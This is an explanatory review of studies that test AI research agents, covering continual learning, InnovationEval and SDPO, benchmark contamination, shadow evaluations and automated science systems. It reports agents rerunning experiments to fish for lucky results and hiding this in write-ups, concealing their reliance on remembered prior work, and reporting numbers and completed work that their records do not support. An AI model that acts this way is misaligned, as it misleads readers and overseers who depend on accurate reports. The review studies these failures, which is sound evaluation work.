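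The researchers also combined the best features with the best prediction model, without further tuning. For the six properties that depend on crystal structure, this reduced the average error by 26.3%, compared with 19.0% for the best single change to each program. This result is slightly less secure than the others because they tried the combination after seeing how the separate parts had done on the held-out data.

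The study is good evidence that an agent can make sound choices from noisy feedback if every candidate is put through the same checks. But the held-out data contained only new examples of the same ten properties. Showing the kind of transfer that Wen and colleagues tested would require the frozen code to help with a property that none of the searches had used.

### Carrying experience to the next task

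Most research agents start every task afresh, so they can't use what they learned on earlier tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their conversation, files and results over a series of related tasks with identical agents that started again each time. The weights stayed fixed in both cases.

Each of the nine series contained three to five tasks, such as forecasting electricity use at different sites or finding the formulas behind different sets of numbers. Agents had 30 minutes per task and could see their scores on development data, but not on the hidden test. The researchers disguised the names of well-known datasets so that agents would be less likely to recall a published solution.

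They measured the quality of the first working solution, the quality of the final choice, and search efficiency. Search efficiency is the best hidden-test score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes, with the score set to zero until the agent has a working solution. If an agent submits a solution worth 80 points after six minutes and never improves on it, its search efficiency is 64. If it submits the same solution after 15 minutes, its search efficiency is 40. The table shows how much each agent gained from keeping its experience, in points out of 100.

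| Agent | First solution | Search efficiency | Final solution | Minutes to first solution, fresh → experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 16.3 → 7.7 |
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 18.7 → 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 9.2 → 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 | 8.5 → 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 11.1 → 7.7 |

Experience made all five agents more efficient, mostly because they produced a working solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached one 9.2 minutes sooner in a 30-minute run. With solutions worth about 73 points, that alone would add about 22 points to its search efficiency, close to its actual gain of 21.3. When Qin and colleagues measured efficiency from each run's first working solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a clear advantage, of 6.6 points. Averaged over the five agents, the experienced agents' lead over fresh ones in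 the best solution found so far shrank from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 1.2 at the deadline.

Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. The researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, and its gain in search efficiency varied by up to 7.1 points. That variation is larger than the average gain for either GPT model, though the researchers call it small. Two of the nine series, on formulas and energy forecasting, account for 87% of Sonnet 4.6's gain in final solutions, so that gain is also less general than it looks.

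Experience had little effect on how well agents chose their final solution. On average, the gap between the best solution an agent found and the one it submitted changed by between −0.7 and +1.3 points. But some individual choices were very poor. In one formula task, Kimi K3 quickly found a simple expression that scored 0.961 on the development data and 0.593 on the hidden test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It kept adding terms until the development score reached 0.99979. The hidden score fell to −1.354 because the extra terms failed on values outside the training range.

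Another experiment tested whether agents benefit from what they learned about a particular problem. Agents started each energy forecasting task afresh, with notes from earlier tasks in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Relevant notes raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points over no notes, and unrelated notes raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. Both comparisons are noisy because there were only four tasks, but they give no sign that knowledge of the earlier problems improved the final score. The gains more likely came from general advice on how to work, which both sets of notes could contain.

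Notes about the task itself may be more useful. In Bespoke Labs' tests, a one-sentence hint drawn from earlier research runs, presumably on the same tasks, raised Claude Opus 5's average score in a short run from 0.441 to 0.547. A full-length run without the hint reached 0.592.

An agent can do worse by applying a correct lesson too strictly. In one of Qin and colleagues' Kaggle series, Claude Opus 5 spent its first task on a large experiment and ran out of time before submitting anything. It then made a rule to submit something within about three minutes, and on the next task it trained a small model on part of the data and tried little else. A fresh copy of the agent combined 11 neural networks and scored 0.998, against 0.978 for the experienced one. Competition for computing power affected these runs, so the new rule may not explain the whole difference.

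## InnovationEval: agents that had and had not seen the answer

Public solutions exist for many of the tasks that research agents train and test on, so an agent's success can come partly from memory. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, reduced this problem by basing its test, InnovationEval, on a discovery that appeared after some models' training data ended. The agent's task is to find something equally useful. Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*.

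The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Post-training is further training of a language model after its initial training on text. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. Epoch compared any improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from January 2026 that neither model had seen.

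### How SDPO learns from mistakes

Ordinary RL gives each attempt a single reward, which doesn't show which part went wrong. A failed program often comes with more information, such as an error message or a list of failed tests. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses this feedback by giving one model two roles. The student attempts a problem. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt, and it assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. If that probability is much lower than the one the student assigned, the token was probably a mistake.

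Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's by minimising

Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | cₜ) ‖ π_θ(· | cₜ, f)),

where cₜ is the problem plus the attempt so far, f is the feedback, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In effect, each possible next token v gets its own advantage:

log [π_θ(v | cₜ, f) / π_θ(v | cₜ)].

In one example, a model asked to write a function that returns the numbers up to n writes range(1, n + 1). The feedback is "Don't include n". Suppose this lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.1. The advantage of "+ 1" is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so training discourages it, while most of the program has an advantage near zero. SandMLE uses the usual alternative, a kind of RL called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which would penalise every token in the failed program equally.

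Hübotter and colleagues tested both methods on 131 programming contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The small model Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after an improved version of GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. The difference between the two methods was 7.6 points, or about ten problems.

### Small gains and repeated runs

InnovationEval expresses an agent's result as a share of SDPO's gain:

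(agent's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method).

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. But it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that didn't come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. They don't separate the effects of the two adjustments.

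Adjusting for time is reasonable because the existing method might also have improved with a longer run. In Hübotter and colleagues' biology experiment, for instance, GRPO brought Qwen3-8B to 35.1% after one hour and 59.9% after five.

Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Its gain was 2% of SDPO's, according to the full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026).

Both models nevertheless reported better results than these. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol left its reruns out. Both models also described their new mechanisms in detail,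 although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

The LiveCodeBench results give a rough idea of how much reruns can matter. Hübotter and colleagues' error ranges for the stable versions of SDPO imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.6 points between runs. If it is one point, the best of ten runs of a method that adds nothing would, on average, appear to gain 1.5 points. That is 20% of SDPO's gain over GRPO, more than Sol's adjusted result. The agents could have done far more than ten runs, since their 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 125 of Hübotter and colleagues' science experiments, which took about 24 GPU-hours each.

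Human researchers select results too. Hübotter and colleagues chose the settings for their science and tool-use experiments using the same scores that they reported. But they did this for both SDPO and GRPO, so the selection should affect the gap between the methods much less than choosing the best run of only one would.

### Models that already knew about SDPO

New frontier models came out while Epoch was preparing its results. Their training data was more recent and probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch tested two of them. In a separate experiment, it gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

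| Agent | Access to SDPO | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Adapted earlier methods | 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Proposed a method with almost no effect | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | Built a partial version of SDPO | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it | Below SDPO |
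| Claude Fable 5 | Paper supplied | Attempted the task with the paper's text | Below SDPO |

Astra's write-up didn't mention SDPO or say that its method came from existing work. But Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO". An agent that came up with the idea independently would have no reason to search for that name, so this is strong evidence that Astra remembered the method. Owen and Bye conclude that memory accounts for most of its score.

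Such evidence is much easier to interpret than a high score alone. If Epoch had examined only the write-up and the result, Astra's method could have seemed like an independent discovery.

Agents that had seen the answer still couldn't match it, partly because SDPO depends on details that are easy to get wrong. The table shows how several versions of SDPO scored on LiveCodeBench. The scores come from slightly different points in training, so small differences between rows mean little.

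| Training method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| SDPO with no stabilisation of the teacher | 36.1 |
| SDPO with test feedback but no successful attempt to compare | 39.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| SDPO with a successful attempt but no test feedback | 42.6 |
| SDPO with the failed attempt also in the teacher's prompt | 44.5 |
| SDPO as recommended | 48.8 |

The teacher changes along with the student. Without something to slow those changes, training eventually breaks down, and even at its best this version did worse than GRPO. Using only the test feedback also did slightly worse. An agent that remembered the main idea but left out one of these details could easily conclude that SDPO doesn't work. That could be why Fable 5.1 abandoned it after several negative experiments.

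Small pilot experiments could also be misleading. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grows with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. An agent that first tested the idea on a very small model to save GPU time might reject it.

Missing details are a less convincing explanation for Fable 5's result with the paper, because the paper describes how to stabilise the teacher and what feedback to use. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. This is reasonable and fits the earlier point about SandMLE that an agent needs skill to turn a remembered solution into a working one.

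### One method and several models

These comparisons suggest that knowing about SDPO helped, but they don't show how much. Astra had seen the paper and Sol had not, but the two also differ in training and general ability, and a better model might have scored higher without any memory of SDPO. The comparison of Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 has the same problem. Testing Fable 5 with and without the paper is more informative because the model's weights stay the same. Repeating that test with several models and several runs of each would give a much better estimate.

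The test also covers only one discovery. SDPO may be unusually hard to find or unusually sensitive to small mistakes, and results for ten methods could look quite different. SDPO is a demanding standard because Epoch chose a method that had worked, while many human research projects find no improvement. A score of 15% therefore doesn't mean Sol is 15% as good as a typical researcher, whose next project might also fail to beat the existing method.

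A paper's date is also an imperfect guide to what a model could have learned. Hübotter and colleagues built on published work about learning from a stronger teacher and about showing models their own mistakes. Sol and Fable 5 could have known both ideas without knowing of their combination. Comparing models trained before and after a paper's publication would miss leakage from earlier papers that contain most of the answer. Here, the earlier work makes the agents' failure more striking, since they had useful material to start from.

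A test of this kind also goes out of date quickly. SDPO became a poor test of discovery as soon as models whose training data included it appeared, which happened before Epoch finished its write-up. Epoch plans to repeat the method with other innovations and will need recent ones each time.

### Familiar competitions and rewritten descriptions

Chan and colleagues' two checks on MLE-bench, which found no sign that memory inflated GPT-4o's scores, used tasks that were already public. The first check defines a model's familiarity with a document as

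F = (1/n) Σᵢ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

the average probability the model gives each token after reading the tokens before it. A high value can mean that the document was in the training data. For each competition, Chan and colleagues averaged the familiarity of its main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which often describe the winning solutions.

This check would miss a solution that the model learned from somewhere else, such as a notebook or tutorial. It could also miss an effect of memory if the best-known competitions are harder, because their difficulty could lower scores enough to cancel out the gain from memory.

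Rewriting the descriptions avoids that problem because each competition serves as its own control. The medal rates were nearly equal, at 8.5% and 8.4%, but their standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points. The result is compatible with GPT-4o losing more than a quarter of its medals when it can't recognise the competition from its description.

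Disguising a competition's description also leaves its dataset unchanged, so a model might still recognise the competition from its column names or images. This is quite plausible, because Chan and colleagues found that an early GPT-4 model could continue the dataset from the famous Titanic competition when given its first few rows.

They also compared the agents' programs with up to 50 public notebooks per competition, and would have disqualified any program with a similarity score above 60%. They found no plagiarism among the medal winners. But this test only detects reused code, so an agent that remembers which type of model won could still pass by writing its own program. Astra's partial version of SDPO could probably pass a similar test for the same reason.

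### Remembered bug fixes

Benchmarks for coding agents have the same problem, because the fixes for their GitHub issues are often public. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination. Anthropic screened its results for Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation.

*SWE Atlas* has newly written instructions but uses public code, so its developers compared the agents' successful changes with the reference solutions to check for copying. On two measures of similarity, Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and 0.16, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08 and 0.14. The developers consider these scores far too low for copied solutions, but acknowledge that they don't rule out that the models remembered something. Like MLE-bench's plagiarism check, this comparison would miss a remembered idea written in new code.

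*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) instead checks whether a model gives the same solution in separate sessions. This doesn't require the model's probabilities, which commercial developers often keep private. The method is useful for detecting memorised code, but a model can repeat a solution it hasn't memorised, because some bugs have one obvious fix. It could also miss a model that remembers the main idea and implements it differently in each session.

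Another sign of memory is that a model can name the file to change before it has looked at the project. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on issues from outside the benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) gives several other possible causes for this gap. The two sets of issues came from different projects and may have differed in length and complexity. People had also selected the SWE-bench Verified issues for clear descriptions, which would make the right file easier to guess. With more closely matched issues, the audit still found a gap in the same direction, but the evidence was inconclusive.

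Liang and colleagues gave the same models different tasks, so task difficulty can explain the gap they found, whereas InnovationEval gives different models the same task, so the models' abilities can explain its gap. File names also don't show whether a model remembers the repair itself.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a more detailed test. Experts divide each issue's description into pieces, from broad to specific, and reveal them one at a time. The model can't see the project's code. Its answers go into one of four categories:

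- no useful recall;
- the affected files or functions;
- the logic of the repair;
- the actual changes or details of the tests.

These categories would be useful for research agents too, because they separate knowing a general strategy from knowing its code. Researchers could group a benchmark's tasks by what the base model recalls, then measure the gain from training in each group. If SandMLE's medals came mainly from competitions that Qwen3 already knew how to solve, the gain should be much smaller on tasks it didn't recall. However, the model may recall some things only when it sees the code or data, and this test would miss those. The test could also count a good guess as a memory once the model has seen most of the description.

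*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination on scores by excluding the issues it identified as contaminated. This reduced the success rates of the top ten systems by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates of all ten systems fell by more than 20% on issues estimated to take one to four hours, but by less than 10% on issues estimated to take under an hour. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder.

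If that is right, a gain on very difficult public tasks could be weaker evidence of skill than a gain on easier ones. But these reductions may overstate the effect of memory, since a model could have solved some of the excluded issues without remembering them. They could also understate the effect if the check missed issues that the model knew.

On Multi-SWE-bench, the reductions differed by at most 3.3% between systems that used the same model in different scaffolds. This is direct evidence for the earlier point that a new scaffold does little to remove contamination.

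Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up a fix, but not from reproducing one that was in its training data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its own rules, which stop agents from retrieving solutions during the test. Its projects and their fixes are older than the models it evaluates. InnovationEval also blocked internet access, but its protection against memorisation in Sol and Fable 5 came from using a recent paper. The same paper did not protect against memorisation in Astra and Fable 5.1, which also had no internet access.

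### Keeping the tasks private

Researchers can also leave the tasks unpublished. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes eight unreleased tasks that resemble research at leading AI companies. The tested model designs experiments and interprets their results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. Each model receives a multiplier based on how much compute its experiments need. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the expert's serial experimental compute has a multiplier of 2.

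Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison used the best attempt from at least two experts on each task. Opus 5.5 also cost about one-thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

This is a much better result than the agents achieved in InnovationEval, but the two tests measure different things. TasteVal supplies a fixed problem and a coding agent to handle the implementation, while InnovationEval requires an agent to find a new method and make it work. An agent could be very good at choosing the next experiment and still fail to invent something like SDPO. Sol and Fable 5 are also different models from Opus 5.5.

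Private tasks should stay useful longer than a test based on a recent paper, because their solutions are less likely to enter later training data. Some leakage is still possible, since a model may have read about a public problem with nearly the same solution. Outside researchers can't check for such overlaps without seeing the tasks.

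## Research questions with no published answer

If nobody has published an answer to a research question, an agent can't remember one or look one up. The grader has no reference answer either, and so has to judge the research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors, who have just spent months on that question, grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

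### Two unpublished papers

Both papers were 2026 submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data has shifted beyond what a tabular foundation model (a general model for data in tables) can handle. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credit, web access and several AI reviewers.

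The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw, which the team patched. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, but not how the agents tested them. The experiments relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, and the agents dropped a hypothesis as soon as it failed one of these weak tests. On the tabular question, the agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one grader called "a huge leap". The graders also found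 both papers very hard to read.

The agents' AI reviewers warned them of many of the same objections, and in 15 rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The team repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It found a better dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

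Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the median forecast among the team's collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". An agent with that chance on each question would fail both about half the time. However, the scores were well below acceptance.

The graders also had a stake in the result. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own answers to the questions, and they are coauthors of the study. The paper discloses that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Outside experts could check for bias by grading the agents' papers and the human ones without being told which were which, although the agents' writing style might reveal which papers they wrote.

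Each question can also be used only once. The personas paper is now public, so later models may train on it, as newer models probably did with the SDPO paper. Every new test needs another unpublished paper and authors willing to spend days on a review.

### Conditions set in advance

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to set the conditions for success before any agent started, so that graders could not adjust the standard to fit the work. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in subjects including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For some follow-ups, the goal is a better score on a known measure. About half are more exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

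Nine agents each attempted all 15. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit, and had to submit a new paper with code and logs. The rubric has three parts:

- **Integrity:** the paper accurately describes what the agent did, and its numbers match the records.
- **Completeness:** the submission includes every required result, file and log.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for a successful follow-up.

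Each part consists of specific questions, and a submission has to pass all of them. The agents knew the conditions in advance. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met if the model judged it met at least three times.

None of the 135 submissions passed all three parts. Only one was complete, and 114 failed on integrity. The last column below counts papers that met at least 90% of the sufficiency criteria.

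| Agent | Integrity criteria met (%) | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Completeness and sufficiency criteria met (%) | Papers close to sufficient, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 11 | 83.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 4 | 80.0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 6 | 74.9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 0 | 71.0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 0 | 60.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 | 0 | 51.8 | 0 |
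| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 0 | 66.8 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 0 | 52.9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 0 | 44.3 | 0 |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the results look worse than scores on individual criteria would. Each submission has about 18 integrity criteria. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one independently would meet all 18 about 40% of the time. Some requirements are mostly about record-keeping. The judge faulted 128 submissions for inadequate files or records, such as a missing training log, compared with 83 for not meeting the scientific targets.

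There is no human comparison either, because nobody had carried out these follow-ups. It is therefore unknown how many of the targets are achievable, and a careful scientist could find that a proposed method doesn't work.

### What the integrity failures were

The most common integrity problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the records in 85 submissions, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. The judge also found that the agent had used held-out data during development in 23 submissions.

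In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand and found 53 without proper support. Six had no source in the agent's files. The other 47 did appear there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another gave the baseline's score as the new method's. The overall pattern looks more like careless reporting than deliberate fraud, but the errors mislead readers just as much.

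Agents also accepted their own checks too easily. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found this problem in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its launch list, then used the same list to check whether everything had finished, so the check reported 41 out of 41 complete.

The exact number of integrity failures depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, and it passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for the official judge. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' work highest, so an OpenAI judge's bias towards OpenAI agents probably does not explain their lead.

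The scientists' own reviews support the judge more strongly. The scientists read papers by three of the agents and made 41 criticisms about whether the work had met its goal, and the judge agreed with all 41. This is good evidence that the judge detects real faults, but weaker evidence about how often it wrongly fails good work, because none of the papers met the scientists' standard.

### ScientistTwo and 107 published methods

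The most favourable results come from Google's ScientistTwo, a system of cooperating agents that tries to improve on published machine learning methods. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested it on problems from 107 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. It beat the published result on 86 of them. The average improvement among these was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, because a few very large gains raised the average. A project typically took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

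For each problem, ScientistTwo receives a specification and the published paper's code, and it starts by listing the published method's weaknesses. It therefore doesn't have to find an important question, choose a measure of success or build a working system from scratch. These conditions are reasonable for a tool that improves existing methods, but they leave out much of what the shadow evaluations tested.

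Each task is to beat a published method, so ScientistTwo can't succeed by recalling that method, but it might recall an improvement that someone else has already published. Of the 107 problems, 43 come from the tests of AutoSOTA, an earlier system whose reported results already included improvements on many of the same papers. Copying AutoSOTA probably doesn't explain the results on the five problems that Nam and colleagues compare in detail, because AutoSOTA changed settings or reweighted existing parts on all five, while ScientistTwo added new components on the four it solved. Still, ScientistTwo checks an idea's novelty against just two papers found with Google Search, so it could easily miss a less prominent paper with the same idea.

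Selection on test scores is a bigger concern. ScientistTwo tests up to eight ideas, each first on part of the benchmark and then on all of it. It adjusts the promising ones and chooses the one with the best results on the full benchmark. It then removes components one at a time to see which matter, and keeps a revised version only if the results improve. The final paper reports results from the same benchmark. As in the weak-to-strong experiment, picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, here by about 1.4 standard deviations if all eight methods are equally good. Adjusting the methods adds more chances to fit the test.

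In one project, the task was to recognise images unlike those a model had trained on. ScientistTwo proposed a method called Procrustes-DS, named after two of its techniques, orthogonal Procrustes alignment and Dempster–Shafer fusion. Its own experiments showed that the alignment added almost nothing and that a simpler rule worked better than the fusion. ScientistTwo dropped both techniques and redesigned the rest of the method, but kept the name.

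On average over six test sets, the final method misclassified 2.17% of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 3.76% for the published method. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from CIFAR-10, the hardest test set, where the rate fell from 19.52% to 12.61%. Results on CIFAR-10 had also guided the redesign, and the reported results come from only one training seed. The drop is large enough that the final method may well be better, but a fresh set of unfamiliar images would give a fairer estimate of how much.

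### Audits and reviewers

Nam and colleagues audited the papers and code from 49 successful projects. All the reported scores were reproducible, and every paper's description matched its code. In an earlier version of the system, which had no agent to correct mismatches between description and code, 11 of the 49 papers contained them. This suggests that a better scaffold could prevent some of the failures in *Into the Unknown*. But rerunning the same code on the same data also reproduces a partly lucky score, so the audit doesn't address selection.

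The AI reviews are less convincing. ScientistTwo revises its papers using comments from a reviewer called ScholarPeer, which accepted 92% of the final versions. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system did not use, accepted 72%. In a test on 49 papers, the second round of revisions raised ScholarPeer's acceptances from 39 to 46, while the Stanford reviewer's fell from 36 to 34. The second round therefore seems mainly to have tailored the papers to ScholarPeer. The Stanford reviewer may also be too lenient, since in the shadow evaluations it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

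Better evidence comes from nine human reviewers, who scored 33 of ScientistTwo's papers and, on average, rated them as highly as the human papers they were based on. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from the system's developers, and reports finding no public release that others could test.

### ResearchGym and the size of the search

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is an earlier benchmark that gave agents less to work with. It uses five highly rated papers from 2025 with the new method removed from each, leaving the data, grading code and older methods. An agent built on GPT-5, asked to beat the best of the older methods, did so in one of 15 runs and completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

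The one success was also mixed. The task was to explain a model's predictions from time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, well above the published method's 0.463, but 0.525 on the other, below even the older method's 0.573. The result counts as a success because the benchmark combines the two measures.

To prevent lookups, Garikaparthi and colleagues limited web searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the papers. Even when they told the agent the main idea of each missing method, it still scored below the older methods on the main tasks. Like Claude Fable 5 with the SDPO paper, the agent had trouble turning a good idea into a working method.

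The difference between ResearchGym's one success in 15 in February 2026 and ScientistTwo's 86 in 107 in September does not measure progress between those months, because the conditions differed. A ResearchGym run had 12 hours and $10 for model calls, while a ScientistTwo project cost nearly 400 times as much and reported the best result of a long search. ScientistTwo also used newer models and could build on the published method, which was hidden from agents in ResearchGym.

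### Improving a score and supporting a claim

These results are compatible because the tasks require different skills. When a program can score every attempt, an agent can try many ideas, keep what works and recover from a bad guess. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score. When an early test failed, they had to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too small, and they usually gave up the idea. *Into the Unknown* sets the direction, but on the exploratory tasks the agent still has to work out which experiment would answer the question and describe that experiment accurately.

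The explanation for a better score can also be wrong. ScientistTwo checks for this. On one medical task, a new design beat the published method on five of six measures, but the system rightly rejected it because general training tricks had produced most of the gain.

InnovationEval's agents showed that success is not easy even with a score to improve, although a much smaller improvement could count as a success in ScientistTwo.

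The difference between the tasks is probably only part of the explanation, since the studies also used different models, scaffolds, budgets and graders. Giving ScientistTwo the 15 directions from *Into the Unknown* would help separate these causes.

### Capability and transfer

These four studies test only finished models, so none of them measures the effect of training. A model that started from a much lower level could fail every open question even after training had greatly improved its research skills. A model could also do well because of its pretraining or scaffold.

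In the same scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the integrity criteria in *Into the Unknown*, while Claude Opus 5 met 60%. Remembered answers are unlikely to explain the difference, because the scientists knew of no published answers. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of Opus 5.5's training helped, or whether that training included similar research tasks.

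The same benchmark could measure transfer if researchers ran both a trained agent and its base model on it. They would have to compare the share of criteria each met, because both would probably score zero under the all-or-nothing rule.

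## How to design a test of generalisation

The core of a fair test is a comparison between a trained agent and its base model on the same tasks. Most of the doubts about the studies so far come from other choices in how the comparison was set up. Suppose a team wants to make those choices well when testing its claim that training on one set of research tasks improves research on other tasks and in other scaffolds.

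The team should first write a claim specific enough to turn out false, because almost any good result would fit a vague one. They could write, "RL on our training tasks raises the share of test tasks solved from 15% to 30%. Neither the families of test tasks nor the scaffolds the agent uses for them appeared in training. The hardware, time limit and style of task description are the same as in training." The last sentence limits the claim, so the result won't cover week-long projects or vaguely worded questions.

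The team also has to decide whether its claim covers only the tasks in the test or all tasks like them. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on the test's own tasks "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar tasks "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim of generalisation concerns generalized accuracy, so its error range has to allow for luck in which tasks the team chose.

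### Holding out whole families

A task family is a group of tasks that share a goal and much of their solution, such as several competitions to classify photographs. If a team splits tasks at random, most families end up in both training and testing. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the official splits of two simulated environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, for this overlap, because they hold out tasks within each family but never a whole family. It instead trains on the easier families and tests on the harder ones. The test tasks are then harder as well as unfamiliar, so it would be better to assign whole families at random.

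If a test set includes the kind of task a system was tuned on, the overlap can inflate a low score much more than a high one. *ADIAS* (2026) describes a system that designs scaffolds automatically. The system tuned a scaffold on ALFWorld's clean-and-place chores, and the scaffold then solved 94.0% of the 134 chores in the official test set. According to the breakdown in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), 31 of the 134 are clean-and-place chores. Even if the scaffold solved all 31, it also solved 95 of the other 103, or 92%, so the overlap hardly matters here. If the overall score had been 40%, the scaffold could have solved all 31 clean-and-place chores and only 22% of the others.

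Research tasks don't come with family labels, so the team has to assign them. It should put tasks that share a dataset or a winning method in the same family, even if their descriptions look unrelated, and keep all synthetic tasks from one seed together. It then divides the families among a training set, a development set for making decisions and a final set for the reported result.

In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a three-way split of this kind. They leave the agent's model unchanged and have another model improve the scaffold's code after failures. For each of two benchmarks, they use 200 tasks for training, 50 as a "gate" and 50 for the final test. They keep new code only if success on the gate tasks doesn't fall, and they chose all their settings without looking at the final test tasks. In a version without the gate, success on the final test tasks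 rose to 30% and then fell to 16%, because later repairs broke things that had worked.

However, Li and colleagues split the data by task, and for the web-browsing benchmark they deliberately spread each type of request across the three sets. The finished scaffold contains special code for shopping, Reddit and map tasks, and the test covers only those three websites. This suits their claim, which is about new tasks from a familiar distribution. A claim about new families of tasks would require holding out at least one whole website, and preferably many.

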